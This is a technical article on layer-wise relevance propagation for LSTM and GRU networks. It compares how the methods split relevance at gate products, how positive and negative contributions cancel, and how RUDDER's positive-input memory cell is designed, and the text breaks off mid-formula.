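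Suppose each of three steps adds a term of 1 to the memory and every forget gate is 0.5. By the end, the first term has shrunk to 0.25 and the second to 0.5, while the third is still 1. The memory is 1.75, so the third step receives 57 percent of the relevance, the second 29 percent and the first 14 percent. Over a longer sequence, the early steps would receive almost nothing.

This bias towards recent steps comes from the model, not from LRP. The forget gates removed most of the first term, and the relevance shares match what is left in the memory. If all forget gates were 1, each of the three steps would receive a third of the relevance.

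For simplicity, Arras and colleagues assume in this derivation that the cell input depends only on the current word. In a standard LSTM, the epsilon rule also sends part of $R(z_t)$ to the previous output $y_{t-1}$, and from there to the memory $c_{t-1}$. Earlier words can receive relevance by this second route even when the forget gate is closed. Under the signal-take-all rule, though, no relevance passes through the weighted sums of the gates, so a word whose only effect is to close a forget gate and erase what came before receives no relevance.

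### Deleting words from film reviews

The first evidence for the signal-take-all rule came mostly from inspecting word rankings. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* applied the rule to the five-class film review model and ranked all the words in 2,210 test sentences by their relevance to the class "very positive". The highest-ranked words included "funnier", "charm", "gorgeous" and "excellent", and the lowest-ranked included "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable". Sensitivity analysis, which ignores signs, ranked "broken-down" and "lackadaisical" among its top ten words.

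The scores also depended on context. For the class "very negative", "n't" received positive relevance before a positive word such as "worth", but negative relevance before "waste". The model reads each sentence in both directions, so later words can affect how it processes earlier ones.

To test the attributions quantitatively, Arras and colleagues deleted words from the same model's input and measured how its accuracy changed. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labeled film review sentences. In sentences that the model classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the attribution is good. In misclassified sentences, they started with the words with the lowest relevance. These were mostly words that counted against the true class,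 so deleting them should raise accuracy.

The comparison included contextual decomposition, a method specific to LSTMs that Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018. It runs the network forwards while splitting every quantity into a part from a chosen word or phrase and a part from everything else. The activation functions mix the two parts, so the method replaces them with linear approximations. The final cell output is a sum of two vectors, and the chosen word's score is what its vector adds to the class score. Scoring every word requires one forward pass per word.

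The results below are averages for removing up to three words, scaled so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion scores 100 when it measures the change in the probability of the true class.

| Method | Highest relevance deleted first | Lowest relevance deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
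| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion (change in class score) | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion (change in probability) | 100 | 100 |

LRP-abs and LRP-half did no better than deleting words at random, and LRP-prop did only slightly better. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it scores words in almost the same way, by removing them and measuring the effect. LRP-all came close to occlusion for the most relevant words, using a single backward pass.

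Deleting words can leave broken sentences unlike anything the model saw in training, so some of the change in accuracy may be unrelated to the meaning of the deleted words. Arras and colleagues got similar results when they set the word embeddings to zero instead. The problem affected every method, so it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 97 against 15.

### Adding and subtracting with one memory cell

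Word deletion tests whether an attribution's scores have the right order and signs, but not whether they have the right sizes. To test the sizes, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs on arithmetic tasks where the correct scores are known.

At each step the network receives two numbers, one of which is zero. At most steps the nonzero number is in the first position and the network should ignore it. At two steps, $a$ and $b$, the nonzero numbers $n_a$ and $n_b$ are in the second position. The network must return $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. In a correct attribution for subtraction, step $a$ has relevance proportional to $n_a$, step $b$ has relevance proportional to $-n_b$, and the other steps have zero relevance.

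The networks were as small as possible, with one memory cell and 17 parameters. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a good solution, and Arras and colleagues collected 50 accurate networks for each task. They trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The numbers in the addition task could be positive or negative, with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, while those in the subtraction task were all positive.

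The table below gives the correlation (in percent) between the relevance of each important step and its number, and the proportion of all relevance, ignoring signs, that went to the two important steps. The figures are averages over the 50 networks.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | Addition: $n_b$ | Addition: share of $a$ and $b$ | Subtraction: $n_a$ | Subtraction: $n_b$ | Subtraction: share of $a$ and $b$ |
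|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

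In the subtraction task, LRP-prop and LRP-abs gave the two important steps about 15 percent of the relevance. Spreading relevance evenly over all 13 or 14 steps would give them the same share, so on average these rules did not distinguish the important steps from the others.

Occlusion and contextual decomposition passed the addition test but failed at subtraction. To subtract, the network uses its gates to keep track of which marked number came first, which it doesn't need to do for addition. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two marked numbers, so its output becomes unreliable when one is missing. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are on the flat parts of their curves, where the method's linear approximations are inaccurate.

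Only LRP-all and gradient × input passed both tests. Gradient × input was much weaker at finding important words in film reviews, so only LRP-all had strong results in both experiments. Arras and colleagues consider the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails on a network with one memory cell is unlikely to be reliable on a larger one, but passing does not prove that a method works on a complex task.

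They do not explain why the other three product rules do so badly. One likely reason is that these rules send relevance into the gates' weighted sums, and the sigmoid's ratio of output to input is large near zero. Suppose a gate's weighted sum is 0.1, with 1.1 from the current word and −1.0 from the previous output. If the gate receives a relevance of 0.3, the epsilon rule gives 3.3 to the word and −3.0 to the previous output. A cell input is less prone to this problem because the ratio for tanh stays bounded.

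### When the gates carry the information

LRP-all did worse on the arithmetic tasks when Arras and colleagues gave the networks more memory cells. They suspect that these larger networks also use gates to store the values of the numbers.

Suppose that a bias keeps the cell input at a constant positive value, while the input gate opens wider for larger numbers. The term that enters the memory then depends on the number only through the gate. The signal-take-all rule would give all the relevance to the cell input, which would pass it to the bias, and the number would get none. Arras and colleagues note that one-cell networks can also rely on the gate in this way when they add only positive numbers. In the tasks they chose, the numbers had to go through the cell input, which suits the signal-take-all rule.

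*RUDDER* also warns that giving gates no relevance can cause inconsistencies. Arras and colleagues found a clear case in a simple game where picking up a money bag opens an input gate. LRP-all gave the money bag no relevance, while LRP-prop and LRP-half gave it some. One remedy is to redesign the LSTM so that information about the input cannot enter through the gates, and the other is to give the gates some of the relevance. The best rule therefore depends on what the gates do in a particular network, and LRP-all works well on standard LSTMs but not on every design.

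### Finding the subject of a verb

Poerner and colleagues tested explanations on larger networks, without changing the input. They trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether the verb in an English Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural, given only the words before the verb. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because of "link", although "editor" is closer to it. When the prediction is correct, a good explanation should usually give the highest relevance to the subject.

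They compared LRP with the signal-take-all rule to several other methods. One was DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline input in much the same way as LRP propagates the output. Their version of DeepLIFT also treats gates as weights. Another was cell decomposition, which is older than contextual decomposition and tracks how much of each step's memory survives until the end. The table below gives the percentage of correct predictions for which each method ranked the subject highest.

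| Method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 86 | 90 |
| DeepLIFT | 85 | 91 |
| Cell decomposition | 86 | 84 |
| Occlusion | 86 | 91 |
| Integrated gradients | 78 | 90 |
| Gradient × input | 73 | 81 |
| Always the last word before the verb | 66 | 66 |
| Random word | 27 | 27 |

LRP-all was among the best methods on both networks, and on the LSTM it was clearly better than the two gradient methods. It did not beat occlusion here. However, the subject is not always the right answer. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is also a good clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the percentages.

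When the LSTM predicted the wrong grammatical number, Poerner and colleagues checked whether the most relevant word was a noun with that number, since such a noun could explain the error. This was true 52 percent of the time for LRP-all and 57 percent for cell decomposition, compared with 12 percent for a random word.

Occlusion was less consistent in a second experiment, which used artificial documents made of ten sentences from different sources. A method succeeded if the word it rated most relevant to the predicted topic came from a sentence on that topic. For an LSTM that classified newsgroup posts, LRP-all succeeded in 79 percent of documents, occlusion of single words in 60 percent and gradient × input in 59 percent. The best result, 83 percent, came from LIMSSE, a method introduced in the same study that fits a linear model to the network's predictions for short pieces of the text.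 But LIMSSE did poorly on verbs because it cannot detect a connection between words that are further apart than the length of the pieces it samples.

These experiments show that the signal-take-all rule can work on networks with dozens of memory cells, despite its decline on the arithmetic tasks. But Poerner and colleagues checked only which word ranks highest, not whether the sizes of the scores are right, and they did not test the other product rules.

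### A conflicting result

Ancona and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about LRP in 2017. According to Poerner and colleagues, Ancona's group deleted words from the input of an LSTM that classifies sentiment as positive or negative, and found that occlusion and gradient × input tied for first place while LRP performed worse.

Arras and colleagues consider this result inconclusive because Ancona and colleagues applied ordinary gradient backpropagation to the products instead of a rule that conserves relevance. In the earlier example, the gate is 0.8, the signal is 0.5, and their product has a relevance of 0.4. The derivative of the product with respect to the gate is 0.5, and multiplying it by the gate's value gives 0.4. The derivative with respect to the signal is 0.8, and multiplying it by the signal's value also gives 0.4. Both factors receive the full relevance, so the total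 doubles. This can happen at each of the three products in every step.

The objection is convincing because the experiment tested a version of LRP that breaks the method's main requirement. It does not prove that LRP with the signal-take-all rule would have won on the same model, though that rule beat gradient × input by 97 to 66 in the similar experiment on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In response to the disagreement, Poerner and colleagues chose the signal-take-all rule for their own tests.

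### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the four product rules on LSTMs or GRUs, so newer work neither confirms nor contradicts the 2019 ranking. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP by scaling relevance so that the total is always 1, which makes scores comparable across layers. The framework accepts any propagation rule that conserves relevance, so it does not specify how to divide relevance between the factors of a product. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) passes this kind of normalized relevance through the layers of an LSTM cell.

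*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) tests other methods of explaining LSTMs, on the task of predicting how many more cycles an engine will run before it fails. Deleting the 20 percent of the input that integrated gradients ranked highest changed an LSTM's prediction by about 36 cycles, and using occlusion's ranking instead had a similar effect. Attention weights from a Transformer trained on the same task led to a change of only 13 cycles. Yet all three kinds of explanation were almost equally stable when the input contained a little noise, so stability is not good evidence that an explanation is correct.

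The same study retrained the LSTM from different random starting points and compared the explanations. The rank correlation was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion, so two networks trained for the same task can rely on their inputs in noticeably different ways. The arithmetic experiments account for this by averaging over 50 networks per task, but the film review results come from a single trained model.

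## When do cancelling positive and negative contributions spoil an attribution?

Two of the works on LSTMs give a general warning about LRP. An appendix to *RUDDER* states that "Methods like LRP have problems with negative contributions which cancel with positive contributions". *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, by Arras and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that LRP and the epsilon rule face "numerical stability issues" when contributions of opposite sign cancel. Both works use the warning to justify a memory cell whose content never decreases. Neither passage gives an example or a measurement, and both cite the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* by Montavon, Samek and Müller.

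The tutorial's account of LRP does not contain this claim. Its closest remark is that small stabilizing terms can prevent division by zero in the alpha-beta rule, which distributes relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. Each denominator in that rule adds up contributions of only one sign, so they cannot cancel.

The tutorial's figures on negative relevance all come from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Gradient × input, which the tutorial calls "simple Taylor decomposition", made 38 percent of the total relevance negative. Montavon, Samek and Müller consider this far more than the proportion of pixels that really count against the class. They blame the method's reference point, which is close to zero and so too unlike the actual image. With the alpha-beta rule, the negative share was 0, 5 or 30 percent, depending on a setting called α. At the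 highest setting, α = 3, negative relevance appeared "in a seemingly random fashion". The rule itself creates much of this, because at that setting a unit with relevance 1 passes 3 to the inputs that raised its value and −2 to those that lowered it, however weak their effect.

They therefore recommend starting with the version that produces no negative relevance and adding some only if necessary. This is a reason to be careful with negative relevance in image classifiers, but it isn't evidence that cancellation inside a unit makes LRP unstable.

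*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that large positive and negative contributions can cancel in a unit's weighted sum and so magnify the relevance in the layer below. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022), which applies LRP to a classifier of heart recordings, warns that the scores can become infinitely large when the weighted sum is very small. Both warnings concern the fraction by which the rule multiplies a unit's relevance, but the size of the resulting scores also depends on that relevance.

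### Four terms in a memory

Cancellation occurs when large positive and negative contributions add up to a small total. Suppose a memory cell with its forget gate fixed at 1 adds the terms 0.9, −0.8, 0.05 and −0.1, one per step, ending at 0.05. This example and its variations below are illustrative calculations, not results from a trained network. With $\varepsilon = 0$, each step receives its term divided by 0.05, times the relevance that reaches the memory cell.

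| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored term | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Score if the memory has relevance 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Score if the memory has relevance 1 | 18 | −16 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The same rule produces both rows of scores, and both conserve relevance. When the memory's relevance equals its value, 0.05, the rule divides and multiplies each stored term by 0.05, which leaves it unchanged. Bach and colleagues note that in a linear network, the messages are the contributions themselves if the relevance of the output is the output itself. When the memory has relevance 1, every score is 20 times the stored term.

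Occlusion is a useful check on these scores. Without the first step, the memory would end at −0.85 instead of 0.05, a change of 0.9. Removing a term from a sum always changes it by exactly that term, so occlusion agrees with the first row of scores, and no step changes this memory by 18.

Multiplying all four scores by 20 keeps their order and signs, but a small change in one term can reverse the signs of the other scores. If the third term were −0.05 instead of 0.05, the memory would end at −0.05, and a relevance of 1 would give scores of −18, 16, 1 and 2. The first step's score would go from 18 to −18, even though that step still raises the memory by 0.9. If the relevance equals the memory's value, only the third score changes, from 0.05 to −0.05.

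Montavon, Samek and Müller propose a test for this kind of behavior, based on the idea that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. They measure the largest ratio of the change in the scores (the sum of absolute differences) to the distance between the inputs. If we treat the stored terms as the inputs, the distance here is 0.1. When the relevance is always 1, the scores change by 72 in total, so the ratio is 720. When the relevance equals the memory's value, the ratio is 1. The first ratio has no upper limit, because the sum of the stored terms can be as close to zero as we like.

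The general condition follows from the proportional rule. Let $m_j = R_j/n_j$ be the relevance of unit $j$ per unit of its weighted sum. Then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{n_j}\,R_j = m_j\,a_i w_{ij}.$$

Each message is the contribution multiplied by $m_j$. If $m_j$ stays bounded as $n_j$ approaches zero, cancellation cannot make the scores grow without bound. The scores grow without bound when the relevance shrinks more slowly than the weighted sum, or does not shrink at all.

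A standard LSTM meets the condition at its memory if LRP starts from the model's own output. Take one memory cell, with an output layer that multiplies the cell output by a weight $w$ and has no bias. The output is $w\,o_T\tanh(c_T)$, and under the signal-take-all rule all of it reaches the memory as relevance. Therefore

$$m = w\,o_T\,\frac{\tanh(c_T)}{c_T}.$$

The last fraction is at most 1 and the output gate $o_T$ is below 1, so $m$ is no larger in size than $w$. At $c_T = 0.05$ the fraction is 0.999, so each of the four scores is almost exactly its stored term times $w\,o_T$.

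*RUDDER* derives the same division of relevance in a different form. Each step receives its stored term, divided by the sum of all stored terms and multiplied by the relevance of the final cell output. That sum can be close to zero if the terms have mixed signs, but the relevance of the cell output is then also close to zero, provided that it comes from the network's prediction.

### Where relevance and value come apart

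The choice of starting relevance can break the condition before LRP passes through any layer. LRP usually starts from the class score, as *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019) does for an LSTM that summarizes text. Starting from 1 for every input makes explanations easier to compare, but it leads to the result in the last row of the table whenever the class score is near zero. Dividing the final relevance scores by their total has the same effect.

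Distributing a probability instead of a score can also cause problems. If a classifier with two classes has a score of 0.05, its probability for the first class is about 0.51. Distributing 0.51 instead of 0.05 among the four steps would give them about 9.2, −8.2, 0.5 and −1.0. Scores near zero are not unusual, because a binary classifier returns them when it gives the two classes similar probabilities.

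In reward redistribution, Arras and colleagues describe the quantity to be redistributed as the predicted return. Redistributing the return that the agent actually received would instead multiply each contribution by the observed return divided by the predicted one. Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.05 from the four stored terms, but the observed return is 1. The multiplier is then 20, which gives the first step a reward of 18 and the second a penalty of 16. The same prediction error matters much less for larger predictions. If the network predicted 2 and the observed return were 2.95, the multiplier would be about 1.5.

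Biases inside the network cause a mismatch between a unit's relevance and the sum of its input contributions. Suppose an ordinary unit has the same four contributions and a bias of 0.95, so its value and relevance are both 1. If the rule assigns the bias its share of the relevance, the inputs receive 0.9, −0.8, 0.05 and −0.1. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator and divides all the relevance among the inputs, they receive 18, −16, 1 and −2. Splitting the bias's share equally among the inputs avoids such large scores, but it adds about 0.24 to each input's score, which changes the fourth from −0.10 to 0.14.

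This may explain some of the images in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), one of the few works that illustrate the problem with trained networks. One of its networks has three dense layers and was trained on handwritten digits against an uneven gray background, reaching 91 percent accuracy on validation data. The proportional rule gave unhelpful scores for this network, and the result for VGG16, a much deeper image classifier, was "quite disappointing". The paper attributes this to small denominators that amplify both positive and negative scores.

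That cannot be the whole explanation for networks of rectified linear units if the denominators include the biases, because the proportional rule then gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input, which involves no division. However, the denominator in the paper contains only the weighted inputs. If the calculation also left out the biases, units with a large bias and a small net input could have produced the explosion just described. Otherwise, more likely causes are noisy gradients and the gray background, whose pixels are no longer zero and so no longer score zero.

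The product rules LRP-half, LRP-abs and LRP-prop all give the gate some relevance, which can be large even when the gate's weighted sum is close to zero. In LRP-prop, the terms in the denominator can also cancel each other. Arras and colleagues tried seven stabilizer values for LRP-prop on film reviews, and 0.2 was the lowest that made it numerically stable.

Under the signal-take-all rule, relevance passing from the memory to the cell input's weighted sum is multiplied only by the gate and by the ratio of tanh to its input, neither of which exceeds 1. Like gradients, the scores can still grow over many steps if the recurrent weights are large, but a sum near zero does not make them grow. The instability that Arras and colleagues measured is therefore evidence about LRP-prop more than about signed memories.

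### Evidence that disappears

Cancellation can also make scores too small. In the four-term example, a stabilizer of 0.05 doubles the denominator from 0.05 to 0.1. If the memory has relevance 1, the steps receive 9, −8, 0.5 and −1, which add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. If the memory has relevance 0.05, the stabilizer also halves the scores, to 0.45, −0.4, 0.025 and −0.05, even though this case did not need stabilizing. Arras and colleagues describe the stabilizer as absorbing relevance when contributions are "weak or contradictory", and the contributions to this memory are contradictory but not weak.

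An actual backward pass loses more relevance, because LRP applies the epsilon rule once per step. The memory held 0.9, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 after steps one to four, and the stabilizer changes the division at each of these values. Starting from a relevance of 0.05, the pass gives final scores of about 0.21, −0.20, 0.02 and −0.05, which add up to −0.02 although the final memory value is positive. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the scores still add up to about 92 percent of the starting relevance.

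*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes this drawback for an image classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. It calls the underlying problem "mapping weight cancellation" and notes that $\varepsilon$ can generate relevance as well as absorb it. For example, if two units have relevance 1 and −0.6, the total is 0.4. If $\varepsilon$ absorbs half of the −0.6, the total rises to 0.7.

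Rectified linear units can lose the evidence completely, even without a stabilizer. A unit that receives 3 and −3.1 has a weighted sum of −0.1 and returns zero. Its relevance is zero, so both inputs receive zero from it. The unit would return 3 without the second input, but the attribution does not reflect this suppression. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, the unit would return 0.1 and, with a relevance equal to its value, pass down 3 and −2.9. By contrast, a tanh unit that receives 3 and −3.1 returns about −0.1 and, with a relevance equal to its value, passes down 2.99 and −3.09.

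An example in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows what this switching does to a whole network. The network computes the larger of two positive numbers from three rectified linear units:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

Gradient × input gives scores of 2 and 0 for inputs of 2 and 1.9, but 0 and 2 for inputs of 1.9 and 2. The output is the same, but all the relevance moves from the first input to the second because one difference unit switches off and the other switches on. The tutorial reports a smooth transition for LRP. The proportional rule cannot produce that result, because in this network it gives the same scores as gradient × input and so makes the same jump.

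Evidence can also disappear when researchers add up scores. The film review model represents each word by 60 numbers, and Arras and colleagues add their 60 scores into one score for the word. Suppose a word had only two numbers, with scores of 0.9 and −0.8. Its total would be 0.1, so it would rank below a word with scores of 0.06 and 0.05. The same happens when we group steps. In the four-term example, a phrase made up of the first two steps scores 0.1, which hides the two largest terms in the memory.

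Conservation justifies adding relevance across units, and *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) relies on it to define the relevance of any group of units as the sum of its members' relevance. The sum correctly gives the group's net relevance, but it can be small even when the group was important, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Summing the absolute values as well would distinguish such a group from one whose members all have little relevance.

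When a unit receives relevance from several places, LRP adds the amounts together. In an LSTM, for example, relevance reaches the memory $c_{t-1}$ from both the next memory $c_t$ and the cell output $y_{t-1}$, and the two amounts can have opposite signs. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) examines this in image classifiers by propagating positive and negative relevance separately. The same parts of an object appeared to receive large amounts of both, and most of the relevance cancelled when the two were combined. The remainder was scattered over places where one sign happened to dominate, with positive and negative spots close together.

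Averaging attributions over many inputs carries a similar risk. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) explains a Transformer that classifies recordings of brain activity, and tests the attribution scores by removing the highest-ranked channels and measuring the effect on the output. Scores computed for each recording achieved 0.804 on this test, while one set aggregated over all recordings achieved 0.393. Cancelling between positive and negative scores may explain part of the drop, but so may real differences between recordings, and the test does not separate the two.

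### Are large scores of opposite sign wrong?

Arras and colleagues interpret conservation as meaning that each score is the input's share of the prediction. That works well when all scores have the same sign, but in the four-term example the first step's share would be 1,800 percent and the second's −1,600 percent. Similarly, a company with revenue of 900,000 and costs of 850,000 has revenue equal to 1,800 percent of its profit. The accounts are correct, but it makes little sense to describe revenue as a share of profit.

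We can still compare the four scores with each other by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 1.85, which gives 49, −43, 3 and −5 percent. These percentages stay bounded when the signed total approaches zero. But they no longer add up to the output, so they describe how the activity in the memory was distributed rather than how the output divides among the scores.

There are good reasons to keep both positive and negative scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* explains that in a regression, a positive score means an input pushed the prediction up and a negative score means it pushed the prediction down. If a film review contains strong praise and strong criticism, two large scores of opposite sign describe it better than two small ones. The output alone can't distinguish that review from one with no opinion, because it is near zero for both.

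Tests that remove inputs support this view. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the version of LRP that includes some negative relevance did best at finding the image regions whose removal lowers the class score fastest. Montavon, Samek and Müller credit its ability to represent evidence against the class. The test removes the supporting regions but leaves that evidence in the image, so the score falls further. In the brain-activity study, the sign also determines which inputs to remove. The model has a single output, which is negative for one of the two classes, so weakening a negative decision requires removing the channels with the most negative scores first.

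The addition task is the most direct evidence that cancellation need not spoil an attribution. Arras and colleagues applied LRP with the signal-take-all rule and no stabilizer, and it recovered the signed numbers almost perfectly. The two numbers had random signs and absolute values between 0.5 and 1, so about one test sequence in ten should have had a correct answer between −0.05 and 0.05. In those sequences, each number was at least ten times as large as the sum. If small totals had distorted the scores, the correlation between scores and numbers could hardly have reached 99.995 percent.

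But in that task, opposite signs are always meaningful because the network has to add the two numbers. In a language model, a negative term may have a different purpose. A cell might store 0.9 at one word and then add −0.8 at the next full stop to clear the memory for a new sentence. LRP would give the full stop a large negative score, even though a full stop is not evidence against anything. The epsilon rule reduces this effect by passing part of the −0.8 back to the earlier words that indicated what the cell had stored. The scores would still accurately describe what entered the memory, but they would mislead a reader who took them as evidence for and against the output.

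## How does a positive cell input prevent cancellation in the memory cell?

If every step adds a positive amount to the memory, the stored terms cannot cancel. *RUDDER* proposes an LSTM cell based on this idea for use with LRP, and Arras and colleagues present nearly the same cell a year later. The two works have four authors in common. The cell prevents cancellation only in the memory. Sums of positive and negative terms remain within each step and at the output layer, and those within a step cause more trouble than in a standard LSTM.

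The cell computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
y_t &= o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid and the constants $a_g$ and $a_h$ set the ranges of the cell input and the cell output. Compared with the standard LSTM, the forget gate has gone, the cell input depends only on the current element $x_t$, and the gates depend only on the previous outputs of the memory cells. The equations printed in *RUDDER* feed $x_t$ to the gates, which contradicts its own assumptions. The version above is from Arras and colleagues.

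### Nine assumptions and their reasons

The forget gate stays at 1, so nothing in the memory decays and early steps keep their full share of the relevance. The original LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) also carried its memory over with a fixed weight of 1. However, a cell with this design cannot reset itself. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, 2000) introduced the forget gate because without resets the memory may grow indefinitely and eventually make the network break down. The positive-input cell therefore suits sequences with a clear end, such as episodes of a game. Its memory starts each sequence at zero, so no relevance can end up in initial content that belongs to no step.

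The cell input's activation function $g$ must be positive. Both works suggest a sigmoid multiplied by 2, 3 or 4, so $z_t$ lies between 0 and that number. Since the input gate is positive too, the memory can only grow. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already used a sigmoid cell input and no output gate in one of their 1997 experiments, for reasons unrelated to explanation. The network had to store the first symbol of a sequence for 100 steps, and it learned to do so in all 18 trials.

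A memory that receives only positive amounts grows even when nothing of interest happens. *RUDDER* calls this the drift effect. Negative biases on the cell input, typically between −1 and −5, and on the input gate, typically between −1 and −4, limit it. With $a_g = 2$ and an open input gate, a step whose input contributes nothing adds 0.54 to the memory if the cell input bias is −1, but only 0.013 if it is −5.

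The memory's activation function $h$ must be zero at zero, so that an empty memory sends nothing to the next layer. Both works use tanh multiplied by 1, 2 or 4. If $h$ were a sigmoid, an empty memory would output 0.5, and LRP would have relevance to pass back but no stored terms to assign it to.

Three assumptions restrict the network's connections. The cell input has no connections from other memory cells, so LRP can assign all of $R(z_t)$ to step $t$ instead of sending part of it to earlier steps through $y_{t-1}$. Neither the input gate nor the output gate has a connection from the external input. An element of the sequence can therefore enter the network only through $z_t$, to which the signal-take-all rule assigns relevance.

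The last assumption, which is optional and concerns training, is that the output gate also has a negative bias. *RUDDER* says this allows different memory cells to be brought in at different times. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had used a negative output gate bias against what they called the abuse problem. Early in training, a network can often reduce its error without remembering anything, and it may turn memory cells into constant offsets that take a long time to free again. A negative bias keeps a cell's output near zero at first, and cells with more negative biases come into use later.

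### The share of each step

The earlier backward pass through the memory of a single cell assumed, for simplicity, that the cell input depends only on the current element. In the positive-input cell this is always true. That pass gave step $t$ a relevance of $m\,(f_{t+1}\cdots f_T)\,i_t z_t$, where $m = R(c_T)/c_T$. Here every forget gate is 1, and under the signal-take-all rule all the relevance of the last cell output reaches the memory, so $R(c_T) = R(y_T)$. Because the memory started at zero, $c_T$ is the sum of all stored terms. As *RUDDER* derives, step $t$ therefore receives

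$$R(z_t) = R(y_T)\cdot\frac{i_t z_t}{i_1 z_1 + i_2 z_2 + \cdots + i_T z_T}.$$

Every stored term is positive, so each step's share of their sum lies between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. The memory never decreases, so the fraction of relevance passed from each memory state to the previous one, $c_{t-1}/c_t$, also lies between 0 and 1. The backward pass through the memory therefore cannot increase the relevance at any stage, and the epsilon rule needs no stabilizer there.

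The same formula holds for a tanh cell input with the same connections, but the bounds do not. The earlier three-step example had input gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and tanh cell inputs of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.7. The table compares it with a cell with the same gates and weighted sums but $2\sigma$ in place of tanh. This comparison and the other numerical examples below are illustrations calculated from the equations, not results from a trained network.

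| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored term, tanh | 0.72 | −0.10 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| Share, tanh | 12.0 | −1.7 | −9.3 | 1 |
| Stored term, $2\sigma$ | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 2.27 |
| Share, $2\sigma$ | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1 |

The lower shares describe a different memory, although they look much more reasonable. Steps 2 and 3 lowered the tanh memory but raise the positive one, so their shares of 0.20 and 0.21 no longer show that they contributed negatively. Swapping the activation function does not preserve this evidence, so a network with positive cells has to learn another way to represent it.

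When LRP starts from the network's own output, the scores of a tanh cell stay bounded anyway. The bounds matter when the relevance comes from elsewhere, for example when the return that the agent actually received is spread over the steps, which *RUDDER* allows. If that return is 1, the shares in the table are the rewards.

### The information in the gates

The cell input depends only on the current element, so only the gates can make the order of the elements matter. Disconnecting the gates from $x_t$ only delays information from reaching them by one step, so a word such as "not" can still close another cell's input gate for the next word. The signal-take-all rule assigns the word no relevance for this effect.

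There is also a theoretical reason to reconsider the product rule. The deep Taylor argument for giving the gate nothing requires a signal that can be zero, and a sigmoid cell input never is. *RUDDER* prefers a proportional rule for products of two positive factors. It first rescales each factor to between 0 and 1 and then divides the relevance in proportion to the rescaled values. If we use each factor's own range, this means

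$$s_g = i_t, \qquad s_z = \frac{z_t}{a_g}, \qquad R_g = \frac{s_g}{s_g+s_z}\,R_p, \qquad R_s = \frac{s_z}{s_g+s_z}\,R_p,$$

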